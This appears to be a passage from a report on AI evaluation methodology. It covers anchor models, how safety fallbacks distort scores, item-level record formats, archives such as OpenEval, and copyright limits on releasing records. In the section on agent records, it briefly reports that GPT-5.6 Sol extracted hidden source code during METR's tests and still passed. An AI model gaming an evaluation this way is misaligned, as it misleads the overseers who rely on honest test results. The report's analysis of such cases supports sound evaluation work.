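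If both figures come from the same answers, we can estimate from them roughly how often the safeguards intervened. Opus 4.8 must have answered 37.6% of the questions correctly, so at least that share went to the fallback. At most 44.4% went to it, since Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself. Fable 5 therefore got between 89% and 100% of the questions it answered right, so its score of 55.56% mainly reflects how many questions the classifiers blocked.

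Whether a model is a good anchor can depend on the benchmark. Using Fable 5 as an anchor on GPQA-Diamond would badly distort the comparison if two labs scored refusals differently. Its score is 55.56% (0.22 logits) when refusals count as failures and 93.18% (2.61 logits) under the other rule, so the benchmark would appear 2.4 logits harder at the lab that counted them as failures. Yet the rule hardly changed Vals AI's overall index, which fell from about 75.1% to 74.9%.

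There is a third option, which is to drop the items that involved the fallback. The results for Fable 5's successor show how much this matters. In Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks on SRE Bench, where the safeguards had their largest effect. The published scores and counts allow all three calculations:

| Rule for SRE Bench | Tasks solved | Score |
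|---|---|---|
| Count fallback-assisted answers | 60 of 262 | 22.9% |
| Count fallback-assisted tasks as failures | 28 of 262 | 10.7% |
| Drop fallback-assisted tasks | 28 of 67 | 41.8% |

None of these is the score Fable 5.1 would get without safeguards. The first includes other models' work, the second treats a block as a lack of ability, and the third covers only the quarter of the tasks that the classifiers did not block, which may be easier than the rest. The third rule is usually best for linking, provided that both labs know which items remain and those items test the same ability as the others.

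Separating the answers is harder in agent tests, where a block can come partway through a task. *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, from the biology software company LatchBio, reports that most refusals on several of the company's benchmarks came after the analysis had begun. By then the model had typically produced about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. If a fallback model continues from that point, both models have contributed to the result.

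Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer restrictions, so Anthropic can compare the two. According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic reported scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal. Safety refusals occurred in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat this comparison without access to Mythos 5.

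The safeguards have also changed since the launch. At first, one of them limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models and didn't tell the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the blogger Willison (2026). Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) that Anthropic apologised two days after launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic later revised the system card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead. A hidden safeguard is especially bad for an anchor model because evaluators can't flag the affected answers.

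In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. The fallback model was by then Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Under either of Vals AI's rules, Fable 5 could therefore score differently on GPQA in September than in June, even though its name was the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the release of Fable 5.1 in September.

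### Anchors outside the range of the test

An anchor can also become uninformative without changing, because the tests get harder. The ECI formula gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. Suppose an anchor scores 50% on a new benchmark, and each year's benchmarks are 14 ECI points harder than the last, which is roughly the pace at which Anthropic's best models have advanced on its own version of the index. A year later, the anchor will score 5% if the benchmarks have ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, or 25% if they have WeirdML's slope of 0.08.

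Under the 10% to 90% rule that Epoch AI uses for scores in its index, the anchor would last about nine months on the steeper benchmarks and two years on the others. Many anchors may therefore become too weak for new tests before their developers retire them. An old anchor can still help indirectly if it and a newer anchor were both tested on last year's benchmark, because the newer one can then link those results to this year's benchmark.

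Faults in the service also have a larger effect in logits when scores are low. R dropped 0.23 logits when its score fell from 35% to 30%, but a fall from 10% to 5% would be a drop of 0.75 logits. The same happens near full marks, where strong models already score on some benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA-Diamond, which Anthropic now considers saturated and plans to stop reporting. That will also remove one of the few benchmarks that many developers have in common.

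### Items that favour a model family

A stable anchor can still produce a biased link if some items suit its family of models better than others. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities, call this differential item functioning (DIF). An item has DIF if equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The Rasch model can include it as an extra term:

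logit(p) = ability − difficulty + family effect

If a Llama model and a Qwen model both have ability equal to an item's difficulty, a family effect of +0.5 for Llama and −0.5 for Qwen gives the Llama model a 62% chance of success and the Qwen model 38%. It doesn't count as DIF when a family does better on an item only because its models are better overall.

DIF is especially dangerous in anchor items. Suppose last year's models were all Llamas, this year's are all Qwens, and the anchor items are 0.3 logits harder for a Qwen than for a Llama of equal ability. The link will then underrate every Qwen model by 0.3 logits, and this year's new items will look 0.3 logits easier than they are because the models that solved them were underrated.

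DIF can come from a second ability that the scale leaves out, such as the coding skill that makes R a poor anchor if benchmark Y is a coding test. A formula with both abilities gives the size of the bias:

logit(p) = general ability + w × coding skill − difficulty

Here w is the weight Y gives to coding skill. When the labs subtract R's logit from N's, the difficulty cancels but the coding term does not. The result is N's lead in general ability plus w × (N's coding skill − R's coding skill). If w is 0.5 and R is 2 units better at coding than N, the link makes N look one logit too weak. The bias disappears if R and N are equally good at coding. With several anchors, their average coding skill has to match N's.

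An item with DIF can still be a good item. If 20 of Y's 200 questions involve code, those 20 may show DIF in favour of model families with strong coding skills when the statistical model includes only one ability. The questions may still be fair tests of a skill the benchmark is supposed to measure, and removing them would change what it measures.

### How stable are near-tied rankings?

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether differential item functioning (DIF) can determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher. They used item-level results for thousands of models on five benchmarks and sorted the models into five families by name: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi.

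They divided the owners (the people or organisations that had uploaded the models) into two halves. They used one half's models to fit a statistical model with many abilities, then looked for remaining family effects. They measured each item's DIF as the difference between its largest and smallest family effects. From each group of items with similar topics and difficulty, they kept the half with the least DIF. They used these items to score the other owners' models, then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped, so that no owner's models influenced the choice of items used to score them.

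A shorter test will reverse some close rankings by chance. Zheng and Yang therefore drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same length and the same mix of topics and difficulty. The table shows how often pairs from different families changed order if their original scores were within one percentage point of each other:

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) |
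|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On each of the first four benchmarks, the low-DIF items reversed more pairs than any of the 1,000 random sets. On MMLU-Pro, a lead of up to one point was barely better than chance at predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF items. The overall rankings were much more stable, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all cross-family pairs changing order.

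Family differences explain only part of the effect. Near-tied models from the same family also changed order more often than they did on random items, by a little over 10 percentage points on each of the four benchmarks. The increase was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger for pairs from different families. No family gained consistently across benchmarks, so the results don't support applying a fixed correction to every model in a family, such as Qwen.

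The main pattern persisted when Zheng and Yang left out each model family in turn, and when they used random sets of items that separated strong models from weak ones about as well as the low-DIF items did. A different statistical adjustment for ability reduced the excess reversals from 16.9–28.6 points to 7.5–23.1, so the exact size of the excess is uncertain. Zheng and Yang also used two language models to label the items' content, but the labels did not consistently explain why some items favoured particular families.

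The study can't show that the low-DIF rankings are more correct. Some family effects may reflect real abilities that the adjustment missed, and all the data come from one collection of mostly multiple-choice or short-answer benchmarks. Still, if the order of two models changes with the choice of items within one benchmark, a link between two different benchmarks can't reliably rank models that differ by one point. Labs that rely on anchor items should check them for DIF and report whether the ranking holds without the items that show the most.

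### A specification for an anchor set

The following requirements are a practical starting point for two labs that want to keep their results comparable for several years. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| About ten anchor models from at least four developers, with no more than three from any one | One developer's strengths or one faulty service should not determine the link |
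| At least four anchors between 10% and 90% on every benchmark, including some well above and below 50% | Similar scores give a poor estimate of the stretch, and extreme scores carry little information |
| At least three open-weight models, stored with a hash and a complete recipe for running them | These anchors remain available after the closed ones retire |
| For every run: snapshot, date, host, API version, prompt, scaffold, temperature, reasoning effort and token limit, plus software and number format where known | A changed score is otherwise impossible to explain |
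| For every item: any refusal, failed request or fallback, and the model that answered | Both labs can apply the same rule |
| A retest of every available anchor on a fixed set of items every three months and before each new link | A service can change without a change of name |
| A monthly check of retirement notices | A quarterly check could miss a 60-day notice period |

The retest needs enough items to detect a change that matters. If the labs treat the two runs as independent, they need at least about 670 items for a drop from 35% to 30% to exceed the 95% margin of error. Comparing the runs item by item usually requires fewer, because both runs use the same questions.

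If an anchor's score changes by more than random error can explain, the labs should first look for a change in the service. If they can't undo that change, they should treat the old and new versions as separate models in the statistical analysis, as Anthropic already does with different configurations of Claude. When a developer announces that it will retire an anchor, both labs should run the anchor and its replacement on all their current benchmarks before the shutdown date.

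## What do item-level records reveal that total scores hide?

An item-by-item comparison also helps a reader who wants to know which of two models is better. Suppose models A and B take the same 500-item benchmark, and A scores 70% and B 66%. A reader who has only the totals must treat them as two independent samples. The standard error of the gap is then

√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.66 × 0.34/500) = 2.9 percentage points

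A's 4-point lead is 1.36 standard errors, below the 1.96 required by the usual 5% test, so it could easily be due to chance.

Item-level scores show how far the two models' successes overlap:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 305 | 45 |
| A wrong | 25 | 125 |

The models get the same result on 430 items, which contribute nothing to the gap. All of it comes from the other 70, where A wins 45 to 25. The paired standard error uses only those counts:

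√(45 + 25 − (45 − 25)²/500) / 500 = 1.7 percentage points

The paired test gives a z of 2.40 and a 95% confidence interval for A's lead of 0.7 to 7.3 points, compared with −1.8 to 9.8 without pairing. The evidence is stronger because mostly the same items are hard for both A and B. An easier or harder set of items moves both scores together, and pairing removes that shared variation. Without pairing, a reader would need about 1,570 items to measure the gap as precisely.

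This test requires item-level records because the same total scores can give different results. A and B would also score 70% and 66% if A solved everything B solved plus 20 more items, which gives a z of 4.6. They would get the same scores if A solved 170 items that B missed and B solved 150 that A missed, which gives a z of 1.1.

The test assumes that both models answered the same items, so the reader should match records by content. Matching by identification number can fail, as it would have in the HELM reproduction. If different labs ran A and B, the test also can't show whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the harnesses.

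### What a complete record contains

Right and wrong marks are enough for the paired test, but they don't explain why A won those 45 items. For that, a reader needs the rest of the record. OpenEval builds each record around one item and attaches every model's response to it. The example on its website comes from WildBench, a benchmark of real conversations with chatbots:

| Part of the record | Fields | WildBench example |
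|---|---|---|
| Item | Benchmark name and version, original content, reference answers | Version 2; a user asks for answers to a set of questions, gets one, and asks again for all of them |
| Model | Name, size, system instruction, settings, tools | Gemini 3 Pro Preview at temperature 0, with at most 12,000 tokens and no tools |
| Adapted input | Exact text sent to the model, solved examples, other resources | The same conversation, with no solved examples |
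| Response | Text, token probabilities, reason for stopping, written-out reasoning | The answers and the reasoning, with a normal stop |
| Score | Metric, judge model, grading criteria, value | 0.78 from GPT-4o, which used a checklist |

The format stores the original item separately from the text the model received. With records like this, a reader could have spotted the prompt differences behind LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores without opening the code. The format also records the judge and checklist, so an outsider can give the saved response to a different judge and see whether the score changes.

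Some fields in an item-level record may hold no information. The WildBench record gives a long response a log-probability of 0, which would mean that the model was completely certain of it, but the record's token list is empty, so the zero is presumably a placeholder. A reader couldn't use this record to apply a scoring rule that needs token probabilities, such as the Berkeley rule for MMLU.

Every Eval Ever splits the information between two linked files. One describes the whole run: who carried it out, whether that was the developer or a third party, the evaluation software, the model, the settings and the total scores. The other is optional and has one entry per item. For an agent that repairs a piece of software, the entry would look like this:

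| Field | Content for an agent's run |
|---|---|
| Interaction type | "Agentic", which requires a full list of messages instead of a single output |
| Input | The bug report and the reference solution, with an optional hash of the two |
| Messages | Everything the model wrote, each tool call and what the tool returned, in order |
| Answer attribution | Where in the transcript the harness found the final answer, and how it extracted it |
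| Evaluation | The score, whether the harness counted it as correct, and optionally the number of turns and tool calls |
| Token usage and performance | Tokens read and written, and response times |
| Error | A refusal, a timeout or a failed request |

The run-level file adds the available tools, the limits and the configuration of the sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works.

The messages matter most for agents. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code during METR's tests, pass/fail records alone would have shown only a pass. The messages also show how far an agent got before a refusal. Usage data can reveal differences between systems with the same score. On CocoaBench, an agent benchmark in Batzner and colleagues' collection, the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster on average.

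This format makes it easy to leave out some details that matter for anchor models. It requires the date the record was created but not the date of the test, so readers may not be able to tell whether a run came before or after a change in a model's safeguards. It also has no top-level field to show which model answered when a fallback took over. Testers can put this in the optional metadata, but two labs might do so differently.

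Converting old logs can introduce new errors. When the project's converter for EleutherAI's harness finds no numerical score for an item, it enters a 0 and marks the answer incorrect. A reader who recalculates a total from such records should first check whether any zeros stand for missing scores.

### Item difficulty and discrimination

A reader who has many models' results on the same items can also study the items themselves. An item's difficulty index is the average share of the available points that models earn on it, so despite the name, a higher index means an easier item. An item's discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on that item and their total scores on the other items.

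If four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the rest of a test, an item that only the two best models solve has a discrimination of 0.89. An item that only the two worst solve has a discrimination of −0.89, and one that only the best and the worst solve has a discrimination of 0. An item that weak models solve more often than strong ones may have a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question, or it may test a different skill from the other items.

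Both measures depend on which models were tested, since a stronger group would make every item look easier. IRT is meant to remove this dependence. Its discrimination parameter plays the same role for a single item as the slope in ECI does for a whole benchmark.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applies the simpler measures to MMLU and to MMLU-Pro, a revised version with more answer options and expert-reviewed items. The analysis covers 567 MMLU items answered by 66 models from before November 2023, and 1,000 MMLU-Pro items answered by 72 models from after June 2024. The table groups the items by difficulty index and leaves out 22 MMLU-Pro items on which every model scored the same, because discrimination is undefined for them.

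| Difficulty index | MMLU items | Average discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 (hardest) | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above (easiest) | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

The newer models earned at least 80% of the points on more than a third of the MMLU-Pro items. Those items do little to distinguish between good models, although the benchmark was meant to be harder than MMLU.

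The hardest MMLU items, in the top row, are more troubling. They make up a quarter of the sample, and fewer than 20% of the models solved each one, although random guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. On average, the stronger models did no better on these items than the weaker ones. Chance explains some of the low solve rates. Other items may have a tempting wrong option, an error in the answer key, or a format that made models lose the point. A reader could look at the responses to find out which, but couldn't tell from a total score.

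MMLU-Pro items discriminate better in every row. The difference is statistically significant in the first four rows except the one for items between 0.4 and 0.6, and the last row has only two MMLU items. MMLU-Pro's creators hoped for this result, but different models took the two tests, so the comparison can't show that the better design caused it.

The researchers checked how much the MMLU-Pro results depend on the choice of models. They drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models from a pool of 122 and recalculated the item statistics for each sample. The new values had an average correlation with the original ones of 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. Leaving out any one developer's models changed little, even for Qwen, which had 27. The values for single items are much less certain. The 90% interval for an item's discrimination was 0.23 wide on average, so a measured value of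 0.1 is compatible with an item that doesn't discriminate at all. Low discrimination is therefore a reason to read an item, but not enough to justify deleting it.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses IRT to look for mislabelled and subjective items on a larger scale, with 114 models and 20,986 multiple-choice items. The items come from factual tests such as GPQA-Diamond and from benchmarks that test whether a model can judge which of several answers is best.

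### A deduction test that followed the answer word

Item-level scores can also show which items models tend to pass or fail together. Factor analysis explains these patterns with a few underlying factors. If a benchmark measures one skill, a single factor should explain most of the pattern.

The OpenEval researchers tried this on Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple artificial reasoning problems. In one item, the text states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The correct answer is always one of four animals. The researchers sorted the items into three clusters by how models performed on them, and then looked at the answers:

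| Cluster | Items in the cluster | Their correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 452 | "Mouse" for 225, "cat" for 221 and "wolf" for 6 |
| Second | 329 | "Wolf" for 326 and "cat" for 3 |
| Third | 240 | "Sheep" for all of them |

The problems cluster almost perfectly by answer word. Answering "wolf" takes as much deduction as answering "sheep", so a pure test of deduction should not split this way. Some models probably favour certain animals. For example, a model might often answer "wolf" because people and animals are commonly afraid of wolves. By the counts in the table, a model that always answered "wolf" would score about 33% without any reasoning, about the same as a model that could solve a third of the problems.

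The same method gave a more reassuring result for MMLU-Pro. The four main factors seemed to reflect kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, more than school subjects. The researchers had GPT-5 propose a label for each factor and then revised the labels by hand, and they treat this part as exploratory. As a check, they compared the models' scores on each factor's items with their scores on GPQA and Omni-MATH (a set of olympiad problems). The calculation factor was related to both, as they had expected.

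### BenchMIRT and the meaning of a safety score

A benchmark's name can mislead readers about what drives its score. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), uses a form of IRT with several abilities to estimate how strongly success on each question depends on each ability. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 open-weight models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions, without specifying what any benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main abilities emerged, which Ai2 identifies as general reasoning and safety. The same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

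Ai2 then correlated the models' scores on each benchmark with these abilities. The table shows the absolute values of some of these correlations, because the direction of an estimated ability is arbitrary.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Link with reasoning | Link with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Safety | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | Safety | 0.14 | 0.90 |
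| XSTest | Safety | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Safety | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Safety | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Most benchmarks measured roughly what their creators intended, but BBQ and WMDP did not. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and the model has to keep track of who did what. A weak model may lose points because it gets confused, so a low score is poor evidence of prejudice.

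WMDP tests models for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and Ai2 counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the safe result. Models that reason better therefore tend to get lower safety scores. If a developer reported that a new model was "safer" on WMDP, readers would need its individual responses, not just its total score, to tell whether it had declined to answer or didn't know the answers.

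A total score can also combine questions that measure different things. HarmBench includes requests for phishing emails and for copyrighted song lyrics, and in Ai2's analysis the lyrics requests had much less to do with safety. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 items, 250 are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and these were related more to reasoning.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion with 192 models and 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks. It found that no single safety ability could summarise the results, and it estimated three. Ai2 found one safety ability, but it analysed different benchmarks and included reasoning tests. Ai2 warns that another mix of benchmarks could produce other abilities, so we can't tell from either result how many kinds of safety there are.

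Item-level results also make shorter tests possible. Ai2 could keep only the most informative 10% of the questions and still rank models in nearly the same order. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that three fixed tests of 25 items each were enough to estimate the three abilities it measures. According to the researchers' summary of the work, patterns of answers can also show when a model has changed without notice. That would be valuable for anchor models, because two versions of a service could have the same total score but fail different items.

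Total scores are still useful for ranking models. The plain average ranked models on unseen questions slightly better than BenchMIRT did. BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a model would get an unseen question right, with 79% accuracy compared with 70% for a simple prediction from the model's overall benchmark score. However, it has not been shown to work on recent models, since all 100 models in the study came out by March 2025. Ai2 also acknowledges that someone could use BenchMIRT's estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

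### Three public archives

All these analyses depend on item-level records being kept and published. OpenEval, Every Eval Ever and the *Measurement Data Bank* from AIMS, the Stanford lab behind the *Validity* chapter, collect these records in different ways.

| | OpenEval | Every Eval Ever | Measurement Data Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 10.7 million responses to 160,000 items | Over 200,000 total scores on 2,273 benchmarks | 92.1 million responses to 8.4 million items |
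| Models or systems | 444 | 22,235 | 781 |
| Item-level content | All entries | Optional, where the source kept it | All entries, but some have no grades |
| Newer models | Include GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro | Include GPT-5, with 452 runs against 4,443 for GPT-4o | 68 released in 2026 |
| Terms of use | "Freely reusable", according to its website | Users should check the original source | Vary by dataset |

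The Data Bank is by far the largest collection, but its size overstates how useful it is. About a quarter of its items come from two datasets, NaturalReasoning and PRM800K, that each cover a single model. NaturalReasoning has 1.1 million questions with one Llama model's answers and no grades. Responses from one model are not enough to estimate an item's discrimination or link two tests. On average, the Data Bank has about 11 responses per item, compared with about 67 for OpenEval.

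The numbers of items and models also vary within the Data Bank. It lists BBQ twice, once with 204,201 items and 7 models, and once with 2,000 items and 81 models. The first is better for comparing a few models in detail, and the second for studying the items.

Of the three, Every Eval Ever covers the most models and is the best for finding out who has reported which score. But about 71% of its runs come from alphaXiv, a source of results from academic papers, which seldom include item-level records. When a contributor corrects an entry, the old version stays permanently in place with a pointer to the new one, so earlier analyses remain reproducible.

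None of the archives covers the newest models well. In the Data Bank, the model with the most items is Llama 3.3 70B for Meta, GPT-3.5 for OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic. Exceptions include a study in which physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and a medical system to 620 clinical questions. Old records are still useful for linking because they preserve answers from retired models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to almost 138,000 items.

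The archives also miss most of what matters in held-out tests. For example, the *ARC-AGI* entry in the Data Bank's AIMS covers 80 systems on 526 items, all from ARC Prize's public tasks. The tasks and results in that entry have different permissive licences (Apache 2.0 and MIT, respectively), so a single licence label for a whole archive can be too simple. Ai2 also chose Apache 2.0 for the trained BenchMIRT model.

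### What records cannot prove

Even complete records don't prove that the tester was honest. A tester could run a benchmark five times and publish only the best run. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points too high on average, even though every record in it is genuine. A tester could also delete awkward items or edit responses. Every Eval Ever checks that a submission has the right format and all its files, and it can store a checksum that reveals later changes to a file, but neither check can reveal what happened before submission.

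Item-level records can also be complete and accurate but come from a test that understates what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance, nearly tripled when OpenAI changed the official settings. A reader with only the records of the lower-scoring run would underestimate the model. Transcripts may offer hints, such as an agent that keeps running out of tokens, but someone has to run the model again to find out how much better it could have done.

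Another limit is that item statistics treat models as independent test-takers, although many models share training data or descend from the same base model. Suppose 72 models take an item and the average correlation between their results is 0.1. The estimate of the item's difficulty is then only as precise as one from 72/(1 + 71 × 0.1), or about 9, independent models. The OpenEval researchers acknowledge that their checks on the choice of models do not show that the models are independent. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians designed IRT.

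The paired comparison of A and B does not have this weakness. It tests whether A would also beat B on other items of the same kind, which requires independent items but not independent models. If A and B are closely related and fail on the same items, the test becomes more precise.

### Who does the work?

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing item-level records need not be too much work for testers, because the expensive part, producing the responses, already happens in every test run. Testers then have to convert the files, check them and upload them. Converters reduce that work, and Every Eval Ever has them for three common harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

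This is convincing for testers who have kept good logs and use a common harness, but less so for those with home-made software or old results whose settings nobody wrote down. A converter can't restore details that were never logged, such as the name of the hosting company. Testers who plan to publish should therefore decide what to save before they start the run, when adding a field takes almost no effort.

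Making the records useful together takes more work and money than releasing them one at a time, as the OpenEval researchers acknowledge. Somebody has to recruit contributors, fill gaps in coverage, correct errors, maintain the formats and pay for storage for years. Batzner and colleagues collected feedback from about 150 researchers just to design their format. OpenEval uses a different format, but the two projects are working to combine their results. A lab that contributes its records bears some of the expense, while competitors get the same benefit for free, so the archives will probably need lasting funding from outside the labs.

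## Which legal and contractual rights limit release?

A tester with complete logs may still not be free to publish them, because one item-level record can contain the work of several people and companies. For example, the record of an agent's attempt at a SWE-bench item can include a volunteer's bug report, source code and a reference solution written by others, and the tester's prompt. It can also include the model's responses, which the tester may use only on terms set by the model's developer. The table shows who may have a say over each part of a record.

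| Part of the record | Who may hold rights | Kinds of right |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The author of the question, text or code, an exam board, or the benchmark's owner | Copyright; database right in the collection; confidentiality for held-out items; personal-data law if the item came from a real user |
| Reference answer | The author of the solution or the benchmark's owner | Copyright if it is more than a letter or number; confidentiality |
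| Model response | Usually the tester, plus the author of any text the model reproduces | Contract; copyright; personal-data law |
| Reasoning trace | The developer, which may not hand it over at all | Contract; confidentiality |
| Score | Rarely anyone for one score, possibly the compiler of a large collection | Database right; contract |
| Metadata | The tester, the developer, and any people the metadata name | Contract; confidentiality; personal-data law |

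Copyright lets authors decide who may copy and publish their original expression. It binds everyone, so a stranger who finds a leaked held-out item online may infringe copyright by republishing it, even though they have not breached a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Trade-secret law can also apply to people who knowingly use a leaked item, if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU's database right protects a substantial investment in assembling a collection, even if nothing in the collection is original.

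### Exam questions, books and code

Section 102 of the US Copyright Act protects original expression but not facts, ideas or methods. Copyright therefore doesn't cover the question "What is 7 × 8?", but it can cover a reading passage, a clinical case or an elaborate puzzle. It may also cover a reference answer such as a two-page proof, though not the letter C. EU law protects a text that is its author's own intellectual creation. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that an extract of eleven words could meet that test, so an item isn't safe to publish just because it is short.

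Exam boards have enforced these rights. In *Chicago Board of Education v. Substance* (2003), a teacher who opposed the city's standardised tests had printed six of them in a newspaper. A US appeals court ruled against him. It held that he could quote questions to criticise them, but that he had not shown why his criticism required whole tests, and that publication made the tests useless to the board. The owner of a held-out AI benchmark could make much the same argument, since published items may end up in training data. The argument is weaker for a benchmark whose owner has already put every item online.

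Many public benchmarks contain items taken from other sources. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, including practice questions for American graduate and medical exams. The Measurement Data Bank from AIMS includes 8,259 items based on Peruvian medical residency exams, problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and a test in which models name a film from its frames. Being able to read such material online does not give anyone permission to republish it.

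Copyright owners can have benchmark items removed without going to court. Evaluators had for years used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems and the source of MATH500. In January 2025, Hugging Face disabled its main copy after a takedown notice from the education company Art of Problem Solving. The notice was only a claim of infringement, which no judge had examined.

### What a benchmark's licence can grant

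MMLU comes with the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and republish the material. However, licensors can grant only the rights they hold. If an exam company owns a question, the students who copied it into MMLU could not license it to others. The licence gives no warranty that the material is free of other people's rights, so a tester who republishes the question takes on the risk.

One benchmark can also contain material under several licences. SWE-bench takes its items from twelve Python projects, including Requests and Pylint. Requests uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which mainly requires people who share the code to keep its notices. Pylint uses the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes the code to do so on the same terms. An agent working on a Pylint bug may print whole source files into its transcript, so the publisher of an archive can't simply put the MIT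 licence on everything. It is less clear whether a project's licence covers the bug reports that users post.

Some dataset owners require users to make a promise in addition to following the licence. GPQA has a Creative Commons licence that allows republication with credit, but people who download it from Hugging Face must first agree not to post its examples online as plain text or images. A tester who agreed to this would break the promise by publishing readable GPQA items in an item-level record, but not by publishing the scores. It is uncertain whether the promise binds someone who got the same items from a third party.

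Copyright is probably not the reason PortBench is private. US copyright does not cover works that federal employees create as part of their job, so any tasks that CAISI staff wrote have no copyright in the United States. CAISI protects these tasks by not releasing them. Others may still own the programs that models have to rewrite.

### Copying for analysis and republishing

A researcher who downloads a million records to estimate item difficulties copies every item but publishes only statistics. The law allows this much more readily than it allows an archive such as OpenEval to publish the items themselves.

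Section 107 of the US Copyright Act allows fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an appeals court allowed Google to scan entire books for a search engine, largely because users saw only snippets that could not replace the books. By analogy, copying a benchmark to calculate statistics has a strong claim to fair use, as does printing a few faulty items to show their faults. Republishing thousands of exam questions in full is harder to defend, especially if their owner sells them as practice material.

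The EU has specific exceptions for text and data mining, which means automated analysis of texts or data to find information such as patterns and trends. They are in Articles 3 and 4 of Directive 2019/790:

| | US fair use | EU Article 3 | EU Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may rely on it | Anyone | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Any, judged case by case | Scientific research | Any text and data mining |
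| Can the owner opt out? | No, but a contract may restrict the user | No, and a contract can't override it | Yes |
| Keeping the copies | Depends on the case | Allowed for research, including checking results | Only as long as the mining requires |
| Republishing the items | Sometimes | Not covered | Not covered |

Under Article 3, a university that wants to reanalyse a published evaluation can copy the records if it has lawful access to them, and keep the copies securely to check its results later. It can't use Article 3 to put the items on a public website. A company in the EU has to rely on Article 4 and must respect an owner's reservation of rights.

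EU law also lets member countries allow quotation for criticism or review, but only from works already lawfully available to the public. An insider could not rely on this exception to expose a faulty held-out item. American law is more flexible, because an unpublished work can still qualify for fair use.

These cases and rules were not written for AI evaluation. Sending items to a model and analysing its responses plausibly counts as text and data mining, but a court could treat the test as an ordinary use of the questions and only the later statistical analysis as mining.

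*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calls for release whenever it is "legally and ethically feasible". To deal with contamination and licensing restrictions, it suggests held-out items, access for verified users, or publication after a fixed embargo. An embargo helps if the restriction expires before the embargo ends, as a developer's confidentiality period may. It does little about copyright, which lasts until 70 years after the author's death in the EU and, for most recent works by named authors, in the United States.

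### Who owns a model's response?

Developers have generally not kept ownership of their models' responses. OpenAI's terms of use of 11 December 2024 transferred to users any rights OpenAI had in the output. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 gave business customers ownership of their outputs, and Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API disclaimed ownership of what its models generated. Under terms like these, the developer has no ownership claim that would stop a tester from publishing the responses.

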